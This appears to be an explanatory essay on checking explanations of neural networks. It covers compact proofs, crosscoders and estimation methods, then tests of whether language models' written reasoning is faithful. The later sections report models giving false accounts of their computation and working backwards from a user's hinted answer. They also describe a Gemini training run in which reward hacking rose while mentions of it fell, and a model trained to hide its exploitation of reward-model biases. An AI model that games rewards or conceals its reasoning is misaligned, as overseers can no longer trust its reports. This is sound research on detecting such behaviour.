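*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring explanations and argues that bounds above zero generally require an account of the causal mechanism. But the 95.3% proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, mainly because of two shortcuts. The averaging argument reduces the number of inputs to check, and the program computes intermediate results once and reuses them. Both can be used on any one-layer transformer of this type, and they would work about as well for a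 network that ignored order and found the largest number in some other way. A short, tight proof supports an account of the mechanism only to the extent that the account made the proof shorter or tighter than the architecture alone would allow.

### Three accounts of group multiplication

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to examine a dispute. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two of them, $x$ and $y$, a network has to name the single rearrangement $x \star y$ that has the same effect as performing both. The set of rearrangements is called a group, and this operation is called group multiplication. The networks have one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number for $x$ to a number for $y$ and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

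In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the result back into a rearrangement. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the network works with cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as all those that move object 2 to place 4. A neuron is nearly inactive when $x \star y$ belongs to its set. When the neuron is active, the network favours answers outside the set, so it narrows down the answer by elimination.

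Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed. In their account, the matrices swap a small set of vectors among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron swaps its corners. One such set for five objects has five vectors, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. When we add up the contributions of these neurons, the score of a candidate answer $z$ simplifies to

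$$\text{score}(z) = C - \sum_{i=1}^{5} \max\big(0,\ a_i - a_{g(i)}\big), \qquad g = x^{-1} \star z \star y^{-1} ,$$

where $C$ and $a_1, \dots, a_5$ are fixed numbers and $x^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $x$. If $z$ is the right answer, $g$ leaves every object in place and there is no penalty. If $z$ is wrong and the five numbers are all different, $g$ moves at least one object to a place with a lower number, and the score falls.

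This account shortens the proof because the score depends on $x$ and $y$ only through $g$. The right answer therefore has the highest score by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and one run of an idealised network is enough to find that margin. Wu and colleagues' program builds the idealised network from the account, computes the margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than this bound.

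The researchers wrote a similar program for the coset account but not for the matrix account, which treats the neurons' part in the multiplication as a black box. They then trained 100 networks. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.75 seconds for the program based on the new account. That program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and nothing for roughly half. The coset program guaranteed 0% for every network.

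The 0.75 seconds do not include the time spent finding the account. The researchers' software repeated the most fragile step of that search several times for each network and kept the version with the highest bound. This cannot produce a false guarantee, because the program checks any account it receives, but it adds time, so the whole process was not three times faster.

### What a bound of zero means

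The coset account is not false, but it leaves too much unspecified, such as how large a neuron's output is when it is active. Wu and colleagues prove that the numbers a neuron assigns to the rearrangements fit their own account if and only if those numbers have both properties described in the earlier papers, and they found both properties in all the networks they examined. They also concede that their coset program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. So a bound of zero is only weak evidence against an account.

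Low bounds were more informative for the new account. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45% did not fit the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. The other 55% had an average bound of 91.7%. The networks that did not fit were also highly accurate, so the researchers might not have noticed the problem without the proofs.

Experiments on the networks had been less able to distinguish between explanations. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by altering a network and measuring how its accuracy changed. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, which cannot use cosets because 53 is prime, and got similar results. For example, reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to zero in both cases, while reversing the signs for both inputs left it almost unchanged.

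But accuracy is a coarse property. The same methods gave no meaningful bounds on the networks' loss, which also depends on how confident their predictions are. The idealised networks had lower losses than the real ones, so even a guaranteed accuracy close to 100% leaves some of the real networks' behaviour unexplained.

### Short proofs from the wrong account

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) relies on the idea that a short proof indicates a correct explanation. It argues that neurons in networks trained on modular addition act like the sample points used to estimate the area under a curve. It uses this interpretation to compute an error bound for all inputs in time proportional to the number of parameters. It treats any relative error below 100% as a sign that the interpretation has some validity.

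The tiny networks that compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$" show how this inference can fail. For all numbers, not just 0 and 1,

$$x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) \;=\; \max(x_1, x_2) \;=\; x_1 + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1) .$$

The left side is $N_Q$ and the right side is $N_P$. A program that uses this identity can rewrite $N_Q$ as $N_P$ in one step and then use an account of $N_P$ to prove the accuracy of $N_Q$. The proof would be short and the bound exact, but the account would describe the wrong network. In general, if there is a short proof that two mechanisms compute the same function, an account of either gives a short accuracy proof for both.

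Wu and colleagues' program does not allow such rewriting, because it compares the parameters of the real and idealised networks. Much of the evidence for their account therefore comes from this comparison rather than from the proof's length. The same issue affects compression more broadly. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes restructuring models into simpler parts without changing their function, and gives a condition under which this guarantees more concise explanations. A simpler network with the same function may be easier to understand, but we would still have to show that the original works the same way.

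A correct account can also leave out a backup mechanism. Suppose a network adds the scores from two separate parts, A and B. A always puts the right answer ahead by 10 points. B always puts it ahead by 2, and never puts any answer ahead by more than that. A proof based on A can treat B as noise, because B could never overcome A's lead. The bound would be 100%, but B would still get every answer right if A were removed, so the proof shows that A is enough without showing that the network needs it. The same method could not certify B while treating A as noise, because a worst-case A could outweigh B. A circuit test that set the other part to zero would accept both.

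### Errors that build up and networks with no short account

A good account can fail to produce a useful bound because small errors multiply. The attention scores in Gross and colleagues' networks come from a product of four matrices. In one network, after the researchers removed the parts they understood, the remaining error could change the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, which is harmless because increasing a number by one changes its score by about 7. But when they bounded the four remainders separately, using a standard measure of matrix size, the bound on the error was 2,732, more than the difference in score between the smallest and largest numbers. A better method, used in the 31.6% proof, reduced the bound to 97.

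Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, an account could correctly describe everything that has structure and still provide no guarantee.

The problem gets worse with more layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to replace handwritten accounts with crosscoders, which are trained to describe a model's activations at many layers as combinations of features from one shared list. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error, then

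$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l .$$

With $K_l = 2$ and a new error of 0.01 at each layer, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. On small language models, the method gave useful bounds within a single layer that processes each word separately, but not for a whole model.

Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. But a stronger penalty halved the performance that the full description recovered in the layer they examined. Reducing one error term in the proof eventually made the description less faithful to the model, which is a mild case of Goodhart's law.

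Some networks may have no short explanation. A network that had memorised 14,400 unrelated answers would work like a lookup table. We could describe its mechanism completely, but we would still have to check every entry, so by this test our understanding would be worthless. We do not know whether the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain are like this or have a short explanation that nobody has found. The share of networks that did not fit their explanation rose to 78% for another group, the 60 "even" rearrangements of five objects.

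### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. For instance, 100 errors of 0.01 can add up to 1, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is now developing such estimates.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average behaviour. The aim is to do at least as well as running the network on random inputs. The general conjecture is that this is always possible, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, presents that conjecture as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under this definition, making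 an explanation smaller helps only if it improves the estimate or reduces the computation needed.

The clearest result so far concerns networks with random parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates their average output without running them on any inputs. The method tracks the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer, starting from a bell curve and correcting its shape. For a given depth and accuracy, sampling takes longer than this method by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes more than 100 times better than sampling. Its advantage grew for rarer outputs, which matters for estimating the risk of a rare but dangerous action.

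A random network has not learned anything, so this success does not yet test an account of a learned mechanism. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this success to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to come. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC still needs tools for trained networks that identify structure as training adds it to the parameters and use that structure to improve its estimates.

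## Language models' written accounts of their own reasoning

A language model can write an explanation of its own reasoning when asked. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared one such explanation with the steps inside the model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

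The arithmetic in the model's reply is correct, and anyone can use it to check that 36 and 59 make 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model had produced its answer, they found a different method. As far as the tracing shows, the reply is a false account of how the model reached the answer.

### Two paths to 95

The model works on the size of the sum and its last digit along two parallel paths. The tracing describes both paths in terms of features, patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9.

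| Path | First feature | Second feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| rough size | add something near 57 | add something near 36 to something near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| last digit | add something ending in 9 | add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate can be off by up to four in either direction and still lead to the right answer, because the numbers with the right last digit are ten apart.

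The reply is partly right, since the model did use the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the traced last-digit path does not carry a 1 to the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features as when they gave the model only the sum.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying. It developed its method of adding separately, as training adjusted its weights, and nothing forced that method to match the explanation.

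### The same sum as a minimal sufficient reason

Suppose we treat the four digits as features and look for a minimal sufficient reason for the output 95. Changing any one digit changes the sum, so for a model that adds correctly, the only such reason is all four digits. Four test runs, each with one digit changed, are enough to confirm that none can be dropped. This result is certain, but it doesn't show how the model adds.

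We learn slightly more by asking why the answer ends in 5. The last digits, 6 and 9, are then a minimal sufficient reason, which we can prove by running the model on all 100 combinations of the other two digits. But the same reason holds for a program that adds by carrying, because it also gets the last digit from 6 and 9.

The model's written reply contains a proof that 95 is the right answer. It also describes a process, whereas readers of a minimal reason have to imagine one. Unlike a minimal reason, though, the reply doesn't give conditions under which the model is guaranteed to output 95.

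### How far the tracing can be trusted

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with a replacement model, which their companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduces. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude that process each word separately. This network uses 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, and for addition they plotted each feature's activity over 10,000 sums. They then calculated how strongly the active features affected one another, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand.

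The imitation is imperfect. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the imitation throughout, from a local one, which corrects its errors. For each layer $\ell$, the local version uses

$$m_\ell = \hat{m}_\ell + e_\ell ,$$

where $m_\ell$ is the original output for the prompt, $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the imitation, and $e_\ell$ is the difference between them. Lindsey and colleagues traced the local version, which also copies the original model's attention patterns. It therefore reproduces Claude's answer by construction, so its getting 95 is no evidence that the traced paths are right. Some of the computation may also take place in the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

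Better evidence comes from changing the original model. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. We should expect this if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 plus 9 is 18.

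Some experiments of this kind are less informative because the researchers' technique holds the earlier layers at their altered values, which makes some effects agree with the traced graph automatically. The researchers also warn that some indirect connections in the graph may not exist in the original model, and they rely most on changes in the model's final output.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanisms. Rival accounts of how language models add include one, summarised by IAIFI, in which the models represent numbers on a helix. The evidence that Claude uses the two paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does no carrying. Carrying could be hidden in the error terms, but Claude's reply would still leave out the paths the researchers found.

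### Inserting a word and reading the new explanation

Most people who use a language model can edit its input, even though they cannot trace its activations. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that insert a word into a question, rerun the model in a fresh conversation, and check whether the new explanation mentions the word. If the word changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out something important.

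In one of their examples, a model had to judge whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implies that he is outdoors. The text also mentions a person entering a building. The model was 99.8% confident that the text left the question open. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it was 93.8% confident that the man was outdoors. It justified this answer by saying that he was sweeping the ground, and did not mention "greyish". In another example, the word "exultantly" changed the answer, and the explanation mentioned it.

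Let $I_i = 1$ if insertion $i$ changes the model's answer and $E_i = 1$ if the new explanation mentions the inserted word. Otherwise, each is 0. The original test, from 2023, measures the share of influential words that the explanations mention:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i} .$$

A model can get a perfect score on the original test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues call a test gameable to a level $\alpha$ if a model can score $\alpha$ even when its mentions are statistically independent of which words matter. They prove that the original test is gameable to 1, the maximum. They also prove that a test based on the correlation between $E$ and $I$ is gameable to at most 0, because a model can score above 0 only by mentioning influential words more often than others.

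One drawback of the correlation is that it depends on what share of the inserted words influence the model's answer. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the influential words and 20% of the rest. By Siegel and colleagues' formula, it scores 0.60 if half of the insertions are influential, but only 0.31 if one in twenty is. Random insertions rarely change an answer, so this drawback matters in practice.

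Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a third score, F-AUROC. Researchers prompt a model for explanations of different lengths and plot the share of influential words it mentions against the share of other words it mentions. The score is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for uninformative explanations and 1 for perfect ones. The model in the example scores 0.80 regardless of how many insertions matter. Larger and more capable models did better on all the scores the team considered, across 75 models from 13 families with 500 million to 72 billion parameters.

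The researchers care about gaming because developers may want to train models to score well. Their theorems rule out high scores for explanations that contain no information about which words matter, but not for explanations that describe the wrong process. Claude's reply about carrying would score very well because it mentions all four digits, each of which affects the answer, and would presumably omit an irrelevant word inserted into the question. Training on these scores could usefully teach a model to mention "greyish" without making its account of addition any more accurate.

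### Planting a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a case in which the model wrote out its working before giving the answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, although the true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model found the correct value of 8 whatever the user suggested.

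Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. The reply about carrying came after the answer, so it could not have influenced the answer. The working with the cosine could be causally faithful, because the model went on to use the 0.8, but it would still be wrong about where the 0.8 came from.

Changing the hint exposes this kind of working without access to activations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses BonaFide, a benchmark based on this idea. Each question includes a hint pointing to a wrong answer, presented, for example, as a user's opinion or an error message. The benchmark keeps only the reasoning texts that end in the hinted answer. It labels texts that mention relying on the hint as faithful, and those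 that omit the hint or credit an invented source as unfaithful.

Wang and colleagues used 1,016 of these texts, written by ten models in response to 541 questions. Of these, 889 (87.5%) were labelled unfaithful. The figure applies only to texts that followed a misleading hint, so it does not measure how often models misreport their reasoning in general. The labels also record only whether a text admits to using the hint, so a text labelled faithful can be wrong about everything else.

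### Looking for unfaithfulness in the activations

Wang and colleagues built a detector, VERITAS, that uses activations to tell faithful from unfaithful texts. It uses a Jacobian lens to translate an activation into the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce later. The researchers took questions for which they had both a faithful and an unfaithful text, averaged the difference in activations at each layer and stage of the reasoning, and found the words that best matched these differences. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly associated with faithful reasoning. For a new text, the detector measures how closely the activations match these words and how the match changes over layers and stages. A simple classifier then labels the text as faithful or unfaithful.

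The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. A detector that labeled every text unfaithful would score 50%. The first figure in each pair is from experiments with Qwen models, and the second is from experiments with Llama 3.1. The five datasets are BonaFide and four labeled by human experts.

| Detector | What it uses | BonaFide | Average of five datasets |
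|---|---|---|---|
| language model as judge | the text | 58.1% / 42.5% | 57.5% / 50.2% |
| answer tracing | output probabilities | 63.1% / 63.2% | 65.5% / 61.1% |
| probe on the last word | activations at one layer | 81.9% / 74.0% | 63.7% / 64.4% |
| VERITAS | activations across layers and stages | 85.2% / 88.4% | 74.9% / 73.7% |

VERITAS did best, and it kept 88–90% of its performance when the researchers applied it unchanged to a different dataset with expert labels. But Wang and colleagues recorded the activations of a small Qwen or Llama model as it processed each finished text, even when a different model had written it. If we gave VERITAS Claude's reply about carrying, it would examine another model's activations as that model read the reply, and the data would not include Claude's two paths.

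The comparison with the judges also needs caution. BonaFide labels each text by whether it admits to using the hint, so a careful reader should do well. The judges were small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so their scores probably understate what a reader can learn from the text. VERITAS may succeed partly by recognising the same admissions from the activations they cause. Wang and colleagues recommend treating its output as a diagnostic tool and not as the true explanation of a model's behaviour.

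### A penalty that changed the wording

A written account becomes less reliable if training rewards the model for leaving things out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

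During training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from about 89 to 80. Because mentioned hacks fell much less than the use of hacking-related words, the model probably also used fewer of those words when it did mention a hack.

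A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse, as Goodhart's law predicts. The model could reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and the training did not distinguish between the two. Google could tell which had happened because it also examined the solutions.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording, but not that it caused the rise in hacking, which training for high scores can produce on its own. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any production model. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

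Other researchers have produced similar concealment on purpose. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers also penalised the language model for mentioning the biases, and it learned to hide its motives when asked about them.

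Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represents the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, but in only one when they removed the dialogue format. Suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The penalty had kept the biases out of the model's answers about itself, but they still affected its behaviour and were visible in its activations. However, the researchers had the advantage of knowing which motive to look for.
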